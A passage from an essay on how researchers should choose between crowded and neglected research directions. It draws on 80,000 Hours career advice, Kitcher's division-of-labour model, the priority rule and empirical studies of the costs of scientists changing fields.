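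An easier case comes from the early days of 80,000 Hours, when Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or to earn money elsewhere and donate it. The organisation needed one chief executive, as well as funding. Todd seemed likely to be better at running it and Matt had the higher earning potential, so Todd took the job.

An applicant usually doesn't know who would take a job if she declined it, or what that person would do if she accepted it. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the hiring managers how much better she would be than the next candidate, and what that candidate would do otherwise. The better the other candidate's alternatives, the stronger her reason to take the job. She can also ask how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept instead of hiring her, which gives a very rough price for her work.

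People can also easily compare themselves with the wrong group. Someone whose friends are all outstanding mathematicians may conclude that mathematics isn't her comparative advantage, even though hardly anyone else working on her problem can do it. Greg Lewis, who estimated what an extra doctor adds, compared himself with a wider group when he decided to leave clinical medicine. He thought he probably had a comparative advantage in research on biological risks, because few effective altruists doing research had medical training and people working on pandemics needed links with public health.

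*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* concludes that real cases of this kind are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. 80,000 Hours thinks they are common enough among effective altruists to deserve some weight, but recommends starting with the job where a person would do the most good if she ignored coordination. That is sensible, because she can estimate her own fit one field at a time, whereas a full comparison requires knowing the abilities and alternatives of everyone who might fill the same jobs.

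### A shortage of people or of money

The marginal value of a research direction also depends on what the newcomer brings. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*, a post on the EA Forum, gives an example of two fields in which output is 100 × √(labour × money) and a unit of output is equally good in either field. The first three figures in the table below come from the post, and the rest come from applying the same formula.

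| Field | Workers | Units of money | Output | Marginal value of a worker | Marginal value of a unit of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 100 | 3,162 | 158 | 16 |
| Carbon emissions | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | 50 | 50 |

Nets have more total resources than carbon emissions, with 110 units against 60, so they are the more crowded field by that measure. But a worker would do over three times as much good working on nets as on carbon emissions. For the same reason, a donor should choose carbon emissions. Adding labour and money together into one measure of neglect would lead the worker to choose the wrong field.

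The formula assumes that output doubles when labour and money both double. If total value instead grows with the logarithm of combined effort, money makes no difference to a worker's marginal value. A worker in nets would then do three times as much good as one in carbon emissions, because nets have a third as many workers. On either assumption, someone offering labour should begin by counting the labour already there.

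Money and labour also limit each other, so fit matters in deciding who should supply which. 80,000 Hours imagines a community of 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, where each person doing direct work costs $2. (These numbers differ from those in the earlier example.) Each Carlie can do three units of good in direct work or donate $4, and each Dave can do one unit or donate $2. If all the Daves donate, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, and the community does 90 units of good. If 20 Carlies donate instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, but the community does only 60 units. So the Daves should donate, even though each Carlie could donate twice as much.

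"Labour" is too broad a category for most decisions. If all ten researchers in B are theorists, an eleventh theorist may add little, while the first experimenter would add a great deal. In a reply quoted in *Towards better EA career advice*, 80,000 Hours wrote that the problems it prioritised seemed to be held back mostly by a need for "a small number of people filling some key roles". Its article on comparative advantage, written before the 2019 survey of effective altruists, described mathematics, philosophy and software engineering as relatively common skills in the community, and operations staff as scarce compared with the need. A philosopher who read at the time that the field was short of people would therefore still have needed to check whether it was short of philosophers. The article's description of which skills were scarce is probably out of date.

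### When everyone moves at once

The movement rule applies to one person moving while everyone else stays put. Suppose that ten people in A are like Q, twice as productive as a typical researcher in A and only typical in B. Each correctly concludes that he should move. If all ten go, effort in A falls from 60 typical researchers to 40, and effort in B rises from ten to 20. On the same curves as before, B gains 19.4 units of good and A loses 19.9, so the world is slightly worse off than if nobody had moved.

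If only five of them had moved, the total would have risen by 2.3 units, the most that any number of these moves can achieve. B would then have 15 researchers, compared with the good effort of 30 we found when we treated everyone as equally productive everywhere. A typical researcher would still add nearly twice as much in B as in A, but the only people available to move are twice as productive in A as in B. A direction can therefore keep a higher marginal value than others without having a shortfall, because nobody who could join it would add more there than in their current work.

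The ten could easily have avoided most of the loss if each had tossed a coin and moved on heads. The expected gain would have been about 2.0 units, nearly 90% of the best possible. They would have needed to know that there were ten of them and that about half should move. Moving one at a time works even better, provided that each person can see what the others have done. The sixth person would see that the ratio of marginal values had fallen below two, and would stay.

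Long training makes it hard for people to take turns filling a shortage. A student who responds to one may need five years to qualify, and meanwhile everyone else who heard about it is qualifying too. 80,000 Hours advises people to consider whether a shortage will last and who will have joined by the time they are ready. Announcements can make the problem worse, because people can't tell from a general call for talent when enough others have answered it. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 quotes an applicant for jobs in effective altruism who summed up the message as "we really, really need people working on these things". The applicant's post had the highest score on the EA Forum when agent18 was writing, so many readers presumably recognised the experience, though the score doesn't show how many people applied for each job.

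### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how scientists spread themselves over different approaches without a central planner. He imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance of success, so every chemist uses it, and they still haven't found the structure.

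Each chemist judged the methods by their prospects and ignored how many others had chosen the same one. To show what they should have done, Kitcher gave each method a function for its chance of success when n people use it:

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the highest chance that the method could reach with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. If there are N chemists, the best number for the first method is

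n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

Suppose that there are 100 chemists, that k is 0.1, and that the chance of success can reach at most 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building. Crystallography is twice as promising, but it should get only about 53 of the chemists. The first few dozen bring its chance of success close to 60%, and after that another chemist does more good building models.

Kitcher then replaced the high-minded chemists with selfish ones who only want to win a prize for finding the structure. He assumed that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so a crowded method becomes less attractive. The chemists keep switching until nobody would gain by another switch. If each method's chance of success rises quickly enough with effort, this happens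 when about p₁N / (p₁ + p₂) chemists use crystallography, which is roughly two-thirds of the chemists in this example.

| How the 100 chemists choose | Crystallography | Model-building | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Each picks the best chance of a prize | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |
| A planner divides them | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |

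So the selfish chemists do almost as well as a planner could, falling slightly short because they compare average values. Each wants a large share of a method's total chance, whereas the community benefits from how much one more person adds to that chance. Model-building therefore stays about 30% neglected, and one more person there would add about 18 times as much as in crystallography. But both additions are tiny by then, so the neglect hardly matters.

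The selfish chemists can also get stuck. In a second version of the model, a method achieves little until it has a critical mass of people, like the new direction with set-up costs. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, and all 100 chemists are using crystallography. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to building models alone would have a 0.1% chance, so nobody switches. But if a laboratory of eight people switches together, each of them has a 0.66% chance. Others then gain by following, until about a third of the community is building models and its chance of success has risen from 60% to 90%. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once may make science more flexible.

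Kitcher also thought that stubbornness and loyalty could keep some scientists working on theories that most others had abandoned. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists appeared to have shown that no force could be large enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thought this was better for geology than if they had given up too. We judge this example with hindsight, knowing that the continents do move. Other scientists persist with theories that turn out to be false. The chemist Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials release. Kitcher thought this did the scientific community no harm, since only a handful of people were doing it.

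### Credit for being first

In practice, whoever makes a discovery first usually gets nearly all the credit, and a rival who was a week behind gets very little. Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that this custom helps society by spreading researchers efficiently among research programmes. He thought it suits science because a second success in the same endeavour usually adds little benefit.

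*Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes how Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists for how much they add to their own project's chance of success. Under Marge, scientists in effect follow the movement rule but seek credit instead of good. The priority rule draws more of them to the project with the higher chance of success, and Strevens argued that this division is closer to the best one.

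Kitcher's example of the chemists can show why the promising project should get some extra weight. Suppose now that either method could succeed independently, and that finding the structure twice is no better than finding it once. An improvement in crystallography then matters only if model-building fails, which has a probability of about 70%, and an improvement in model-building matters only if crystallography fails, which has a probability of about 40%. This raises the best number of people for crystallography from about 53 to about 56. Someone who is rewarded for improving her own project, whatever happens to the other one, has no reason to consider how likely the other is to fail.

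Credit can also differ greatly from counterfactual impact. *Winner take all science* (dynomight, 2023) recounts that many people were trying to find the structure of DNA in the early 1950s, and that Francis Crick and James Watson worried that Linus Pauling would find it first. If Pauling had been six months behind, their work would have brought the discovery forward by six months, but they would have received all the credit for it. Someone attracted by such credit may choose a problem that enough people are already working on.

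The priority rule also exaggerates differences in fit. *Scientific Collaboration* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert 2015) uses a deliberately crude model to show that small differences in efficiency can become large differences in success when only the first to finish gets the reward. A researcher who is slightly slower than her rivals may therefore get little credit in a crowded direction. This gives her a stronger reason to leave than her productivity alone would, which is useful if she moves to a direction that has too little effort, but harmful if the direction she leaves still needs her.

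The argument that second place is worth little assumes that the first result was right. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that the defence of the priority rule by Kitcher and Strevens depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and questions them with evidence from research on science. If many published findings are false, as Ioannidis argued, then a second team that repeats the work does something valuable but gets almost no credit for it. We should therefore expect less replication than would be good.

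### What researchers can see

In all of these models so far, each scientist knows how many people are using each method and how the chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens when scientists know less, using a simulation in which 500 scientists choose between two equally valuable projects, one of which needs more people. They scattered the scientists over a 35-by-35 grid and let each one see only the colleagues within a certain distance, which represented how well scientists communicate, not where they live. The scientists chose one at a time in random order, and repeated this ten times so that they could settle into a stable division between the projects.

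When everyone could see everyone else, the simulated scientists behaved as Strevens had predicted, and under Marge most of them chose the harder project. When they could see no further than 12 units, which covers a little over a third of the grid, a majority chose the easier one. When they could see less than seven units, nobody worked on the harder project. A scientist who sees 60 colleagues instead of 500 believes that almost nobody is working on either project. If that were true, one more person would achieve more on the easier project, so everyone chooses it.

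Wrong beliefs about difficulty did less damage. Muldoon and Weisberg gave the scientists varying estimates of how easy each project was, which were correct on average. Even when the typical error was as large as the true value for the harder project, only 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project. This rose to nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. With only 50 scientists, 17% ended up on the wrong project even when errors were small, this time because they chose the harder one too often. For a community of several hundred, seeing who is working on what seems to matter more than judging difficulty well.

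The simulated scientists treat the colleagues they can see as the whole community, a mistake that real scientists could avoid. In 2011, Muldoon and Weisberg considered letting the simulated scientists extrapolate from a sample but doubted this would help, because scientists mostly talk to people who work on similar things and have no good way to find out how large their field is. Researchers have since sorted millions of papers by subject, as Schmallenbach and colleagues did for diseases, so a newcomer can get a reasonable count of recent work, but not of projects that people are about to start.

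Strevens has also examined the weaknesses of the priority rule. He wrote that, if all goes well, fashionable ideas that already have too many people working on them should attract no more. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) investigates ways this can fail, leaving scientists crowded together. Muldoon and Weisberg think the rule makes crowding worse whenever scientists can't see the whole field, because it adds to the pull of the project that too many of them have already chosen.

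### Deciding the number in advance

A market would correct many of these errors through prices. If too few people made cloth, its price would rise until enough people switched to making it. 80,000 Hours points out that people trying to do good have no such signal, so they have to find out what others are doing by word of mouth, through surveys or from employers. The best choice also depends on whether others would change their plans in response. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, and there is room for only one person there, Carlie should do research and achieve two units instead of none, even though the ideal division would be for her to do outreach and him to do research.

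TsviBT complained that nobody keeps a list of who is working on what in AI risk. Such a list would let people take turns, and it would be more useful if it included people in training and people who have decided to move. With such a list, the ten researchers in A who are like Q would each have seen that nine others were planning the same thing, and they could have agreed which five should go.

Besides publishing a list, funders and employers can reward people for choosing neglected work. *Incentivizing Autonomous Workers* (2023) models an organisation whose members choose freely between two tasks and differ in which they prefer. The organisation wants a particular proportion of members on each task. It can offer those who choose the understaffed task a bonus, priority for a scarce non-monetary prize, or both. Because preferences differ, a modest reward will move those who were nearly indifferent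 and leave the rest where they are. A research funder could likewise offer a fixed number of fellowships in a direction with a shortfall, and choose applicants partly by how little they would give up elsewhere. In the case with one vacancy in B, that funder would pick Q over P.

A fixed number of fellowships prevents an overshoot only if the number is right. To set it, the funder has to estimate how much effort would be good and consider that the people available may be much more productive where they already are.

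## What happens to researchers who change direction

Applying the movement rule requires an estimate of how productive a researcher would be in a new direction, and she can usually only guess. Economists and sociologists have studied people who did move, but they can count only papers, citations, university places and grant money, not the good that research does. People who move also differ from people who stay, often in ways that no database records.

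### Recognition after a move

The *pivot penalty* is the fall in a researcher's impact as she moves further from her past work. The term comes from the working paper *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, which measured how far new work departs from what the same people did before. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the paper's data but lists other possible explanations for the pattern. One is that a paper that opens a neglected direction may wait years for citations, until other people arrive to build on it. Another is that journals' preferences changed. The reviewer also questions the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis, and thinks the paper does not sufficiently explore the benefits of pivoting.

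A researcher who changes fields can lose recognition even if her work is as good as before. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* points out that researchers become more visible within a community by specialising in its subject. Someone who leaves that community loses the readers who know her name. The paper also cites evidence that the highest-impact papers combine unusual pieces of knowledge, which a specialist is less likely to do alone. But a team of narrow specialists can make such combinations, so a newcomer with the right collaborators may not need to master all of her new field.

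Selection could bias the estimated penalty in either direction. If people tend to move when their work is going badly, some of the apparent loss would have happened anyway. But if only people with good reason to expect success move far, the average researcher would lose more by moving than they did.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined whether applicants to doctoral programmes are penalised for changing discipline. A pivot of average size lowered an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%, a relative fall of 5.3% (confidence interval about 1% to 9%).

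We can put that figure into the movement rule. Suppose a student could apply either in her own field or in a neglected one, would be equally productive in both, and would contribute nothing if rejected. Her chance of a place in the neglected field is 94.7% of her chance in her own, so she should apply there if the marginal value is at least 1/0.947, or about 1.06, times as high. With the largest penalty in the confidence interval, the threshold is 1.10. In the earlier example, direction B was worth 3.3 times as much as A, so a penalty of this size would not change her choice.

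If she also progressed more slowly once admitted, the threshold would be higher than in this illustration. The illustration also treats the penalty as an effect of pivoting, but applicants who pivot may be weaker or less committed in ways the statistical model did not account for.

A recommendation letter from someone in the new field may help. Applicants with a recommender in the field they were applying to had an estimated penalty 74% smaller than those without one. The difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it was on both alternative measures. Even if the difference is real, it could come more from preparation than from the letter, because professors may agree to recommend only outsiders who have already learned a good deal about the field.

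### The price of moving an established scientist

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change what they study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses records from the NIH, the US funder of medical research. The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also runs competitions on topics it chooses. These competitions typically offer $2–3 million for a topic as narrow as brain tumours in children (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*).

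These competitions are a good test for anyone interested in neglect, because one of their purposes is to fill gaps. NIH staff told Myers that they design the competitions around areas where the agency has no active grants. The director of its mental health institute said one of his aims was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

Myers compared the text of each call for applications with what each scientist had already published. He scored their similarity by counting shared topics, giving more weight to rare ones. Pairing roughly 140,000 potential applicants with competitions produced about 20 million pairs, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. He then estimated how far extra money makes up for an unfamiliar topic, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist would expect.

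Familiarity with a topic had much more effect than money on whether scientists applied. In one version of the calculation, a scientist's chance of applying rose by 17.5 in 10,000 when the topic was one standard deviation closer to her past work, and by 4.1 in 10,000 when the money was one standard deviation greater. Most of the response came from scientists whose past work was already very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

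To get a scientist to choose a project one standard deviation further from their last one, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much funding. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be somewhat closer to her last project than average, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average distance from it. She would need the fourfold increase to choose the second project over the first. Both are vaccine trials in monkeys, and people who recommend neglected directions usually mean a much larger change.

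*The elasticity of science* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the cost of that one-step move at an extra $1 million a year. Myers's 2019 summary gives roughly $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's work, which is common in the data. Grants in one of his samples averaged about $1.9 million over their whole life, so the NIH would have to offer about twice as much as usual. The scientist would spend the money on research, so not all of it would be wasted.

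These sums measure what scientists want in return for moving, which may be very different from what the world loses when they move. They partly reflect real obstacles, such as laboratory equipment that often costs more than $100,000 and knowledge that is useless in another field. They also reflect taste, since a virologist who loves her subject may demand a large sum to leave it and then do equally good work elsewhere.

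The topics may also have affected the estimate. If the NIH runs these competitions on subjects that scientists dislike, part of the price reflects the subject rather than the distance. Myers also notes a possible influence in the other direction. Congress asks for research on particular diseases, partly in response to lobbying. It tends to favour diseases with a heavy burden and good scientific opportunities, which may attract scientists.

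Myers also checked what happened to researchers who won grants. Two equally good proposals could have different chances of funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, so he could separate the effect of a grant from the merit of the applicant. In the targeted competitions, he found that winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the requested topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

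If learning the new topic had been the only obstacle, we might expect winners to stay once they had learned it. Perhaps they went back to subjects where they still had equipment and a reputation. But the effect is measured against the losers, so it would also fade if they gradually took up the topic without the grant. A funder who wants to fill a lasting shortfall would have to keep paying if winners went back, whereas if losers took up the topic anyway, the grant mostly brought the work forward.

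There was no clear sign that the targeted work was less successful. With the fullest set of controls, winning a grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in, a measure based on citations, by about 7% in both the targeted and the open competitions. The published abstract concludes that more productive scientists may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research, whereas the 2018 draft had judged the costs and benefits to be about equal. These results don't contradict the pivot penalty, because the move was short for most applicants. They suggest the NIH can fill some gaps at a reasonable price by attracting researchers from nearby fields.

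Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders almost always expect the money to produce research. A scientist stuck in a poor direction therefore has to give up her own time and output to change, even when the change would benefit others enough to justify the loss.

### Rewards for untried topics

A researcher can also take a risk without leaving her field, by working on a question in it that nobody has tried. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, asked whether scientists get enough recognition for doing so. They used about 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers to build a map in which each chemical is a point and a line joins two chemicals once a paper has mentioned both. By 2008 the map had 181,078 chemicals.

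The team then classified what each new paper added. A *repeat* project contains only pairs of chemicals that are already linked. A *new* project links at least one pair of known chemicals for the first time, and a *jump* introduces a chemical that wasn't on the map. Riskier projects received more citations on average:

| Type of project | Mean citations per published paper | Chance of publication at which it matches a repeat project |
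|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | – |
| New | 11.00 | 76% of a repeat project's |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% of a repeat project's |

The last column is the repeat figure divided by each of the others. For example, if scientists publish 80% of their repeat projects, a new project would need a 61% chance of publication to bring in as many citations on average, and a jump would need 52%. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed that often, and concluded that the extra recognition doesn't make up for the risk. But failed projects leave no paper, so the team could not measure how often projects fail, and their conclusion depends on a guess about that rate.

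The breadth of the studies may also explain the citation gap. An article that mentions three chemicals contains three pairs, while one that mentions ten contains 45, so a broad study is more likely to include a pair that nobody has linked before. Broad studies may attract more citations whether or not anything in them is new.

Scientists still take more risks than they would if they cared only about average citations. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists are hoping for a spectacular success. The unusual strategies were more common among winners of 137 different prizes than among typical scientists, and they were also more common in the most highly cited papers. This evidence fits the explanation but is a poor guide to anyone's prospects, because a list of prize winners leaves out scientists who took the same risks and failed. Some winners may also have felt free to take risks because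 they were already successful.

The number of untried pairs for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008, yet the mix of strategies hardly changed. Over the whole period, 85.8% of the links in published papers were repeats. Foster and colleagues read this as a growing focus on established knowledge at the expense of new opportunities. They accept that scientists can rule out most untried pairs without an experiment, but think that many worthwhile ones remain. The map can't show how many, because it records only whether anyone has published on a pair. The right amount of effort for most untried pairs may well be zero.

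The map measures how new a project is to everyone, which can be quite different from how new it is to the person doing it. A chemist who tests an untried pair in her own speciality takes a risk but hardly changes direction. If she instead joins a crowded field far from her own on the map, she makes a large change without doing anything unusual. Someone who enters a neglected direction from outside may face both a pivot penalty and a high chance of failure.

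In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), James Evans, one of the team, suggested changing who bears the risk by rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or by funding people without tying the money to one project. A researcher with several projects can risk one of them failing. This resembles Kitcher's point about laboratory directors who can move a whole group.

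### Learning periods and career stage

A loss of productivity matters much less if it is temporary. Suppose a researcher works at half her usual productivity for four years after moving. She may then recover completely, recover to 75%, or stay at half for good. The table gives the ratio of marginal values at which moving breaks even, as an illustration with invented losses:

| Working years left | Full recovery | Recovery to 75% | No recovery |
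|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2 |

If researchers fully recover from the loss of changing direction, someone starting out needs only a slightly better direction to make the switch worthwhile, because she has 31 productive years after the learning period. Someone eight years from retirement needs one that is a third better. If the loss never shrinks, age makes no difference. We can't tell which case applies from a single average penalty across many movers; we would have to follow the same people for years after they moved.

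The table assumes that the new direction stays equally valuable for the rest of the researcher's career. If others will fill the shortage within eight years, a 25-year-old should use the bottom row too. But she may not lose four years. A new doctoral student has to learn a field whichever one she picks, so she risks losing only the use of what she learned in her first degree.

Changing direction early should therefore do little harm to a career, and the small penalty in doctoral admissions fits that. But *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive 10% of scientists switched topics less than other scientists during the first 12 years of their careers, and more later on. The pattern remained when the team excluded productive scientists whose papers had few citations.

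This is a correlation, and the paper offers an explanation in which switching does no harm. Young scientists may switch often because they are bored, or because their area is too hard for them to produce anything. Among senior scientists, being productive may make switching easier, since productive ones are likely to have the money and staff to start something new. So the finding doesn't show that a young researcher will publish less because she moves, or that an older one will publish more.

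Even a temporary loss can be serious early in a career, when a researcher still has to prove herself. Young scientists under pressure to publish often prefer small, safe experiments that journals will accept. If a student produces nothing for three years while learning a neglected subject and then can't find a job, she never gets the 31 good years in the table. Someone with a permanent post can survive an unproductive period but has fewer years left to benefit from the change. The best time to move may be before committing to a first field, or soon after getting a secure job.

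Established scientists also have more to leave behind. Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, stopped working on cold optical lattices (atoms held in place by light) around 2001, after more than a decade. He told Physics Today (2024) that the decision was hard because he had "inertia, funding, reputation, and knew the people in the field". Another physicist said that switching meant building a new team and finding new collaborators. He didn't know how tolerant his colleagues would have been if his moves had failed. Both were looking back on changes they had made, and it is harder for a magazine to find people whose moves ended their careers in physics.

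Lack of skill explains only part of the difficulty of changing direction. Myers cites research which found that after a scientist dies unexpectedly, people from neighbouring fields move into that scientist's field. He suggests that they then face less competition or fewer gatekeepers. These newcomers presumably had most of the skills they needed before the death. If so, an outsider can't conclude that she would be bad at the work just because she struggles to get into it.
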